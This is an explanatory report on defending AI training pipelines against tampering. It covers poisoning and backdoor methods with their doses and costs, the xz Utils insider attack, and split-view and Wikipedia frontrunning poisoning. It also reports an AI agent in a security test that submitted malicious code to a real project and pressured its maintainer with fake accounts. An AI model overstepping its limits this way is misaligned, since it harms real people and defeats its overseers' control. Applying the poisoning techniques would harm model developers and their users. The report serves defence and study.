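# Protecting AI training pipelines against tampering with data and weights

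## What can be tampered with in training a model, and who might do it?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. The training pipeline is everything that turns raw data into a released model, including the software and hardware. Developers collect and filter text, train the model on it for a long time (pre-training), shape it into an assistant or agent with shorter rounds of training (post-training, which includes fine-tuning on worked examples), and then release it. A change at almost any point can end up in the weights, where nobody can read it the way a programmer reads a line of code.

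Security engineers distinguish three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, availability means that the system runs when people need it, and integrity means that nobody has changed data, code or weights secretly or without authority. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality without changing the model, while an employee who slips extra examples into a fine-tuning dataset breaches integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that integrity gets too little attention. Companies prevent outages because they cost money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework against the theft of weights, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

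### From web crawl to released file

Pre-training data comes largely from crawlers, programs that copy public web pages in bulk. Anyone who can publish a page, or comment on someone else's, can put text where a crawler may copy it. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. An attacker needs no inside access to do this when the data comes from public web pages.

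The developer then filters the crawl to remove spam, duplicates and low-quality text. An attacker inside the company could replace a filter with a weaker one or, less noticeably, corrupt the filter's training data. Someone who can only read the filter's code can still learn what it rejects and write poisoned text that passes, so keeping the code secret also helps protect the integrity of the data.

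Training code and a configuration file control the training run. The configuration file specifies the datasets, their proportions and the training settings. Changing one line can add a dataset or multiply the influence of one already included. The code depends on software packages, compilers and chips that the developer did not make.

Post-training uses smaller datasets, most of them private, along with human ratings and a reward, the score the model is trained to increase. Anyone who alters the reward changes which behaviour training reinforces. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect poisoned data from the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Outsiders also have a small opportunity to tamper, since a coordinated group can skew users' ratings of a chatbot's answers if the company trains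 on them.

Throughout the training run, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Crude edits to a checkpoint, such as setting some weights to zero or adding noise, leave traces that developers can find by comparing the checkpoint with their logs. Banerjee, in an essay on the same subject, suspects that fast-moving developers may skip the comparison. A more worrying attack is a weight swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the approved weights with its weights, bypassing every protection on the data. The swap can happen in checkpoint storage, in the file that the company publishes, or on the servers that run the model for customers.

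### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort these attacks by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else.

Performance tests catch sabotage more easily than subversion, although Banerjee notes that some damage may not show on benchmarks and that a drop in scores does not reveal its cause. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text with a known share of corrupted tokens (words or pieces of words). They compared the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted constants. If the damage depended smoothly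 on ε, a would be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and the mechanism they propose to explain this gives values below 2, so that small doses do more damage than the smooth calculation predicts. Because the damage still depends on the share, an outsider who wants to make a model generally worse has to supply more bad text as the corpus grows. The shares in these experiments were also larger than those in studies of targeted attacks.

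Of the several kinds of subversion, a general political slant is the easiest to find, because it shows up whenever a tester asks about politics. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so ordinary testing can miss it. Banerjee points out that if a trigger fires in many situations, it is likely to fire during testing, so a designer who wants the backdoor to stay hidden has to choose an obscure trigger that reaches few targets.

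A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one party's interests without the developer or users knowing. It doesn't need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the most serious long-term threat, though they judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for anyone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the problem as more immediate. According to its abstract, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and auditors who see only the model's answers cannot detect them.

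### Three attackers

It matters who is attacking, because a defence that stops an outsider may do nothing against an insider. Three types of attacker cover most cases.

The outsider can edit only public web pages. They do not know which pages the developer will use and cannot see its code or data, but they can download published filtering tools and practise getting past them.

A patient insider has legitimate access and behaves well for months or years before tampering, like the contributor who put a backdoor into the compression tool xz Utils in 2024. Among employees, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and junior engineers, who handle data and weights every day without much visibility.

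A state-level attacker is an intelligence service or similar body that can combine recruited staff, undisclosed software flaws and access to suppliers. Its main restraints are the diplomatic consequences of discovery and competing uses for its best tools.

| Step | Outsider's way in | Patient insider's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Posting or editing public pages | Adding sources to the collection list |
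| Filters | Practising against published filters | Reading, weakening or replacing them |
| Code and configuration | Proposing changes to open-source packages | Changing code or settings within the job |
| Post-training data and reward | User ratings, where the company trains on them | Editing datasets or the reward |
| Checkpoints and released file | None without a break-in | Swapping weights, given storage or deployment access |

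A state-level attacker can use either column and can add break-ins and tampered hardware or software.

Banerjee and Aarne list four threat actors and judge nation-states the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system, citing their motive, money and record of operations against other critical technology. They consider insiders moderately likely to attack, since the prospect of prosecution deters some of them. They give terrorist organisations the same rating but a lower chance of success, because limited skill and budgets confine them to crude poisoning of public data. They leave out criminal gangs, which can make more money from ransomware. These assessments are judgements based on motives and past conduct, because too few integrity attacks have come to light to rank actors by frequency.

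The last actor on the list is the misaligned AI agent, a system whose goals have drifted from what its developers intended. Banerjee and Aarne do not assign it a likelihood. They thought the models of the time probably could not carry out such an attack but might soon be able to, for instance by tampering with the training of a successor. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human personnel and that existing insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted. For judging defences, such an agent resembles the patient insider because it has legitimate access and may behave well for a long time, but the threat of prison, which deters some human insiders, does not deter it.

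### How much poison an outsider needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, for a total of 72 models.

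The backdoor made the model print gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test it, the team had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the phrase, and counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training tokens, which for 250 documents was 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

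Gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce. It is useful only for disruption, and a user would notice it at once. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, called the behaviour low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did find the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples with two other backdoors, a switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, compliance with harmful requests. The fine-tuning result held as they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This result is more relevant to attacks by insiders and contractors than to attacks by people who edit web pages, because fine-tuning data rarely comes straight from the web. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training.

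Anthropic also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this difficulty for comments on other people's web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Without posting anything on live sites, they replaced existing comments in the stored copies with poisoned ones and ran the pages through an open filtering pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages would carry a poisoned comment into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the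 corpus, a number that automated commenting can manage.

The estimate is weak because nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. The comment rate may also overstate attackers' opportunity, as some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not show.

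More harmful behaviour seems to need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents with clean post-training. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. A rare string that the attacker must plant where the agent will read it worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest model. With this second kind of trigger, reducing the poison to 2,500 documents lowered success in a single run from 20.0% to 1.4%.

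By the same proportions, 0.1% of that corpus is roughly half a million documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an outsider would have to comment on nearly 400 million pages to place that many. Choosing sites carefully would lower the figure, but on present evidence a lone outsider could plant the gibberish backdoor and probably could not plant a dependable version of the harmful one. Hu and colleagues did not vary the size of the corpus for a given model, so their results do not show whether a constant number of documents is also enough for the harmful behaviour.

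Whether clean post-training removes the poison depends on what the model learned and when. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived every later stage, and more strongly in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that a general preference for one brand over another, with no trigger, mostly faded. At 0.1% poison, the preference shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's choices by 19.0 points before fine-tuning and 2.6 points after it, and larger models kept proportionally less of the shift than smaller ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a later round of clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Post-training may therefore remove poison, but developers cannot rely on it.

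Real cases are few, and the accounts of them conflict. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Banerjee's essay describes a different episode, in which Pliny's X posts containing many instructions for bypassing safeguards accidentally gave Grok 4 a working backdoor. In a footnote, Banerjee reports knowing of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning repositories.

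### Five tools for noticing a change

Most defences of integrity rest on a few techniques that show whether something has changed. One is the content hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common formula, the fingerprint of a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so anyone who recorded a file's fingerprint can later check whether the file has changed.

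A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into one. For four files, A, B, C and D, the first step is to hash each file. The next is to hash A's and B's hashes together, and likewise C's and D's. Hashing those two results together gives the root, which changes if even one letter in C changes. Someone who holds the root can confirm that C belongs to the set with only two other values, D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. For a million files, about twenty values are enough.

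An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the fingerprint stored beside it, but a digital signature makes the change detectable. Suppose Ana, who runs a data team, has a private key that no one else has. She uses it to compute a signature from the root, and anyone can check the signature with her matching public key. If Ben edits file C, the root changes and the old signature no longer matches. Ben cannot make a new one without Ana's key. The signature gives no protection if Ana is the attacker. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommend signing trusted revisions of training data and recording the data's origin.

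People can add entries to an append-only log, but they cannot remove or alter old ones without leaving evidence. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives the example of a log with three records. An observer saves the root of the log's Merkle tree, and later someone adds a fourth record. A short calculation, called a consistency proof, shows whether the new tree still contains the original three records unchanged. If someone has rewritten record 2, no valid proof exists. The method works only if an observer kept the earlier root, and it cannot show whether record 2 was true in the first place.

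The remaining technique, reproducible builds, applies to software. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the file that computers run. An attacker can change the program during that process. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. Suppose a company's server builds a data-loading tool and two engineers rebuild it on their own machines. If the engineers' hashes match each other but not the server's, the server should be investigated. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* recommends this kind of agreement among independent parties to counter attacks on the build process. Comparing builds does not help when the malicious code is in the source, because every rebuild will include it.

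## What does the xz Utils backdoor show about a patient insider?

The attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor put only part of the malicious code in the program's public source.

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone, when a volunteer going by the name Jia Tan turned up in 2021. In early 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on a large number of servers without logging in. Almost all of Jia Tan's work took place on public mailing lists and the code-hosting site GitHub, so investigators could date nearly every step.

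Programmers on a project like this keep the source code in a repository, a store that records every change and who made it. A proposed change is called a patch, and it becomes a commit when it enters the repository. Maintainers have the right to make commits and publish releases. Distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which are complete versions of Linux, build releases from thousands of projects and pass them on to users.

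### Two years of useful work

According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan's first patch to the project, sent on 29 October 2021, added a small file of text-editor settings. More patches followed that look harmless even in retrospect, and Collin first merged one in February 2022.

In April 2022 someone signing as Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Another correspondent, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether part of the project was still maintained, and in June suggested that Collin hand some of it over. Collin answered that this was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appear nowhere else on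 the internet, even in data breaches, and Cox thinks the attacker probably invented the people behind them.

By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan was making commits directly. Cox dates their first release to March 2023. Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified the work line by line in *Wolves in the Repository* and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently, answered users' questions and wrote the release announcements, taking over Collin's jobs one by one. When the project moved to GitHub, Jia Tan set it up there and put their own address in the bug report form.

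### Narrowing the tests

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs, feeding them large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. In March 2023, Jia Tan changed xz's OSS-Fuzz contact address from Collin's to their own, and Collin approved the change.

In June a contributor calling themselves Hans Jansen sent patches to speed up one of the library's calculations. The patches used ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between several versions of a function when it starts. The backdoor later used this feature to run its own code early enough to replace a function in another program. Collin reworked the patches before Jia Tan merged them. It is still unclear whether Jansen was part of the plot or a real person with a real improvement.

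Two weeks later Jia Tan asked Google to switch ifunc off in the fuzzing tests, saying it clashed with one of the testing tools. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* how the request was approved. An automatic check labelled it ready to merge because it came from a registered contact with a history of contributions to the project, and a person then quickly approved it. A Google engineer later pointed out that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests. The clash was real, and Cox allows that the request may have been innocent. Either way, more than seven months before the backdoor went in, the automated tests stopped covering the feature that the attack needed.

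### The backdoor and the rush to ship it

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several compressed files to the project's test folder, two of which contained the backdoor in disguised form. Compression software is routinely tested on such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it can handle them. According to a note that predated Jia Tan, many of the test files had been made by hand and had no source in a more readable form.

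This did nothing on its own. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 along with a release archive, a file containing the source code for distributions to build from. GitHub generates such an archive automatically from the repository, but developers of C programs often make their own and add ready-made build scripts. Jia Tan's archive contained an altered copy of a standard build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution built the package, the script decoded one test file into another script, which decoded a second test file into machine code and added it to the library.

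The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify it to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops services on Linux. The modified OpenSSH loaded systemd's library, which in turn loaded the xz library. The backdoor replaced a function that checks signatures during login. It ran a hidden command only if the connecting user had the attacker's private key, so nobody else could trigger it by testing a server from outside.

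Jia Tan then came under time pressure. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz automatically, which would apparently have defeated the attack, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, had also begun to report faults at the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan published a sham fix on 8 March. The next day they replaced the two test files, saying they had regenerated the files so that others could reproduce them, and released version 5.6.1. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to adopt the new version, and Debian did so two days later.

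Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while investigating SSH logins that used too much processor time. He reported it privately to Debian and other distributions on 28 March and published a warning the next day. By then the malicious versions had reached Fedora test versions and Debian's development branches, but Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They think Jia Tan timed the release to get into the next versions of Red Hat and Debian, both due within weeks.

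### Would the usual controls have caught it?

Lins and colleagues suggest that projects like xz require a second authorised person to approve each change before it enters the main code, as many projects already do. The history gives little reason to think this would have been enough. Collin did look at several of the preparatory steps, including the ifunc patches and the new testing contact. In late February 2024 a one-character slip in a test program disabled Landlock, a Linux security feature, in xz. Cox notes that the commit lists Collin as the person who entered it and thinks he probably overlooked the slip. The test files were unreadable bytes, like the rest of their folder. The build script never entered the repository, so a rule about repository changes would not have covered it. A second-reviewer rule would have forced the attacker to find another approver, but someone who had apparently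 invented several supporters might have invented one more. That would be harder inside a company, where approvers are real people.

Identity checks would have made those inventions harder. Debian's maintainers meet in person and inspect each other's documents before they trust a new member's signing key, and Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could ask for a government-backed digital identity before promoting anyone to maintainer. They also note that an attacker can get around this by stealing an identity, deceiving the authority that issues it, or bribing or threatening its real owner. An intelligence service could presumably provide genuine documents in a false name.

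Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether it was one person. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) identifies two time stamps from the same day in June 2023 that are an hour and a half apart in real time but carry time zones five hours apart, which is hard to explain by travel. But the time zone comes from the user's computer, and anyone can change it. Lins and colleagues infer from the operation's length and complexity that a well-funded organisation was behind it. If so, an identity check would have kept out amateurs, but this attacker could probably have got past it.

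Signed releases would not have helped, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer who could sign them legitimately. Lins and colleagues recommend also recording each release in a public append-only log, so that a maintainer can spot a release made with a stolen key. In this case nobody had stolen a key, and a log would have recorded the malicious release as Jia Tan's.

Building from the repository would have stopped the attack in the form it took, because the test files would still have been present but nothing would have unpacked them. Arch Linux switched its xz package to this method on the day of Freund's report. The practice was uncommon at the time. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on and found only 10 that used the archive generated directly from the repository. They could not trace the source of nine, and the rest relied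 on separately made archives or other channels.

Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the backdoor, since every rebuild from Jia Tan's archive contains it. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown the extra script, but the two normally differ, so it would have looked routine unless someone read it closely. Lins and colleagues therefore want projects to generate release archives automatically, from instructions that reviewers can read, and to store the commands that create test files instead of the files themselves. An attacker with two years to prepare could have adapted to these rules, but would have had to hide the malicious step in readable text.

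Monitoring behaviour might have helped detect the attack. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson et al., 2025) compares the two maintainers' records from January 2022 to June 2024. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time they altered a file, compared with 47 for Collin, and made their largest changes around the time the backdoor was added. Some commits were made at unusual hours. Jia Tan's GitHub messages also split most cleanly into two writing styles, which might mean two authors, although this kind of clustering also finds groups in one person's writing.

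These signals are weak. Jia Tan had submitted harmless code at odd hours before, and the size of their changes varied so much that the standard deviation was nearly four times the average. A large share of translation work, which involves long files, may explain some of the difference. The comparison also covers only one known attacker and one honest maintainer, so it cannot show how many honest newcomers would trigger the same signals. Przymus and Durieux are pessimistic about this. They found only eight malicious commits, while Colomar counted 690 commits by Jia Tan, including some copies of the same change on different branches. By those figures, a reviewer picking commits at random would have had to read dozens to expect one malicious commit, and the rest would have looked like the work of a keen volunteer.

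### A five-step pattern

The case breaks down into five steps, and each has a counterpart in training a model.

| Step | In xz Utils | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Earn trust | Small fixes, translations, code reviews | Months of reliable work on data or infrastructure |
| Gain authority | Commit access, release rights, control of contact addresses | Ownership of a dataset, a filter or checkpoint storage |
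| Weaken a check | ifunc left out of automated tests | An exemption from filtering, or a narrower evaluation, with a plausible technical reason |
| Hide the change where reviewers do not look | Binary test files and a script found only in the release archive | Bulk data files, or a step between the version that people review and the version that training uses |
| Hurry the release | Requests to distributions to adopt the new version | A late change just before a training run or a launch |

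The xz Utils backdoor is one case, and another insider might skip a step or take the steps in a different order. For example, an employee whom an attacker recruits after years of honest work has already earned trust. Lins and colleagues likewise say that in open source, bribing an existing maintainer may be cheaper than planting a new one.

Trust earned in one project also carried over to others. Google's service accepted Jia Tan's request because they were a maintainer of xz, and on 20 March 2024 Collin sent a patch that would have listed Jia Tan beside him as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An engineer with a good name on one team at an AI company might likewise get access to another team's data without much questioning. Przymus and Durieux add that automation makes trust easier to earn. Jia Tan already seems to have used translation software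 and grammar checkers to find easy contributions, and language models can do much more of this. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, so that the person who runs it does not gain a reputation from them.

The weakened check was probably the best chance to intervene early. A skilled attacker can hide a payload almost anywhere, but a request to test less has to go through the people who run the tests. A developer could require more scrutiny for changes that remove a filter, a test or a log than for changes that add code. This rule would flag many harmless changes, because engineers often narrow tests for good reasons, and Jia Tan gave a good reason too. But it would still have required someone other than Jia Tan to review the ifunc request and ask what the tests would no longer cover.

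Training data offers much better hiding places than a folder of test files. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in the 2025 pre-training experiments total roughly two megabytes of text, in corpora that no team reads in full. The processed copy of a dataset is a close equivalent of the release archive. A reviewer may approve the list of datasets in a configuration file while the training job reads a processed copy made later, and a swap in between will not show up in the review.

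### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI company knows more about its employees than Collin could know about Jia Tan. It has interviewed them, knows their legal names, pays them, and can log what they open and copy. These advantages matter mostly because they make a throwaway identity useless and give the police someone to look for. But Lins and colleagues consider employment contracts a rather weak deterrent, because a careful insider chooses actions that have an innocent explanation. Logs are similarly limited. The xz repository recorded every commit Jia Tan made, but that record became useful only after Freund had found the backdoor by other means.

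Freund's investigation is harder to reproduce inside a company. He had no role in xz and needed nobody's permission to take the software apart, and once he published his findings, specialists around the world joined in within hours. Only a company's own staff and the outside testers it admits can investigate a private training pipeline. Lins and colleagues report that many experts on the case believe similar attacks are possible in closed software, where fewer people could investigate them.

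A backdoor in model weights would be harder to remove than the one in xz. After the discovery, Collin reviewed almost three years of commits and removed the malicious ones, along with some others that were not worth keeping. Debian had already returned to an older version on the day of Freund's report. A poisoned model has no list of changes to review, because training blends every document's influence into the same weights. The developer can remove the poisoned data and retrain from an earlier checkpoint if it knows which data that is and when it went in. A backdoor in the weights would also be unlikely to cause the kind of slowdown that led Freund to the xz backdoor, because the computer does essentially the same arithmetic for each token whatever values the weights have.

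The xz backdoor was ordinary code, built to do the same thing every time someone presented the right key. A behaviour trained into a model is less dependable for an attacker, as the experiments on command-line agents showed. An insider who wants a reliable result would therefore have reason to test the poisoned model before release, and the company can log the computing time and access those tests need.

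### A similar attempt by an AI model

In July 2026 an AI model tried a much faster version of the same approach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing several models on a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replays of the situation, the model often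 attacked even where it answered, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

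## Does hashing a training dataset keep poisoned data out?

Many large training datasets have the same weakness as the xz release archive, because what a trainer receives can differ from what people reviewed. But with a dataset, an outsider can exploit that difference without earning anyone's trust.

### Why the data can change after review

Storing and sending billions of captioned images is expensive, and copying other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. Curators, the people who choose what goes into a dataset, therefore often publish a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and trainers download the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. Smaller research collections do the same. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs whose curators publish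 only the addresses because of copyright and bandwidth.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting attack split-view poisoning. The curator visits an address and sees a harmless picture. Months later, the trainer visits the same address and receives whatever its current owner chooses to send. The list of addresses hasn't changed, so anyone who reviews it will find nothing wrong.

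An attacker can take over a website's domain without breaking into the site, because owners rent domain names for a fixed period and anyone can take over a name when its owner stops paying. In May and again in August 2022, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a seller was also offering it. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000. A later version of the paper added three datasets released after the first version.

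| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Hashes of the content, by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, rarely checked |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes, rarely checked |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the warning |
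| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Approximate hashes only |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | No |
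| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | No |

Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

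The team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether people still download these lists. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict standard, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error every time, so nobody received poisoned data.

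In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the dataset, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model misclassified the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, worked for 90%. Ten targets is a small sample, but $60 would buy far more poisoned images than these attacks used. For language models, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a simple disruptive attack survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

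Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found one in CC3M, owned by a speculator who was serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The LAION-400M search was weaker because nobody had kept the original images, so the team could compare only numerical summaries of them. By August 2022 about 183 million images, nearly half the dataset, no longer matched their summaries. The team checked the domains behind only a sample of these, so an attack could have gone unnoticed among the many harmless changes.

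### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and publishes complete snapshots instead, so every trainer who uses the same snapshot gets the same text. Vandals can edit almost any page, but volunteers usually undo the damage within minutes. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a page just before the snapshot process copies it. Volunteers still repair the live page, but the bad version stays in the snapshot.

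The attack depends on timing, and Wikipedia takes its snapshots on a regular schedule. The English snapshot starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. Several programs copy the articles in order of ID at a steady pace, so each article comes up at about the same point in every run. Wikipedia publishes the start times, and anyone can estimate when an article was last copied by checking which of its edits are in the previous snapshot. In most cases, Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

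They also studied 18 months of edits to see how long bad ones last. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has to edit early enough to be included in the snapshot but late enough that the edit isn't reversed first. With the best timing, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made the timing assumptions pessimistic for the attacker, but they left out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on offenders. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, which would be hard to do unnoticed from a few accounts. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the success rate reached 25.3% in the most vulnerable edition.

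Hashing the snapshot does not stop this attack, because the poison is already in the file when the curator computes the hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest two changes to the schedule. First, Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes raises the share of reversals that arrive in time from 50% to 90%. Both changes work less well for obscure articles and small languages, where few people are watching. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

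### Building a manifest

Hashing works against split-view poisoning and later tampering with stored data. The basic tool is a manifest, a signed list of files and their hashes that specifies a dataset's exact contents. A full defence has seven steps.

1. Hash each item when the curator accepts it, and include its label or caption. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, joins each item's identifier, its label, the hash of the raw file and the hash of the processed file, and then hashes the result.
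2. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. For five billion items the hashes take up 160 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, and checking one item takes about 33 values.
3. Sign the root and publish it in an append-only log. Dahme uses a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, because a future forger could otherwise fake old records.
4. Pin a dated snapshot. The training configuration should name the exact root, so that a job cannot pick up whatever version happens to be newest.
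5. Keep the data in write-once storage, which lets people add files but not overwrite them. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate places and re-hashing them periodically.
6. Verify at load. The training job recomputes the hashes and stops if they do not lead to the signed root. A job that reads data in pieces can check each piece as it arrives, which leaves no time for a swap between the check and the use.
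7. Log every transformation, such as filtering or removing duplicates, with the hash of the input, the version of the code and the hash of the output. Banerjee and Aarne would also record each web page's address and collection time and, for text that a model wrote, which model wrote it.

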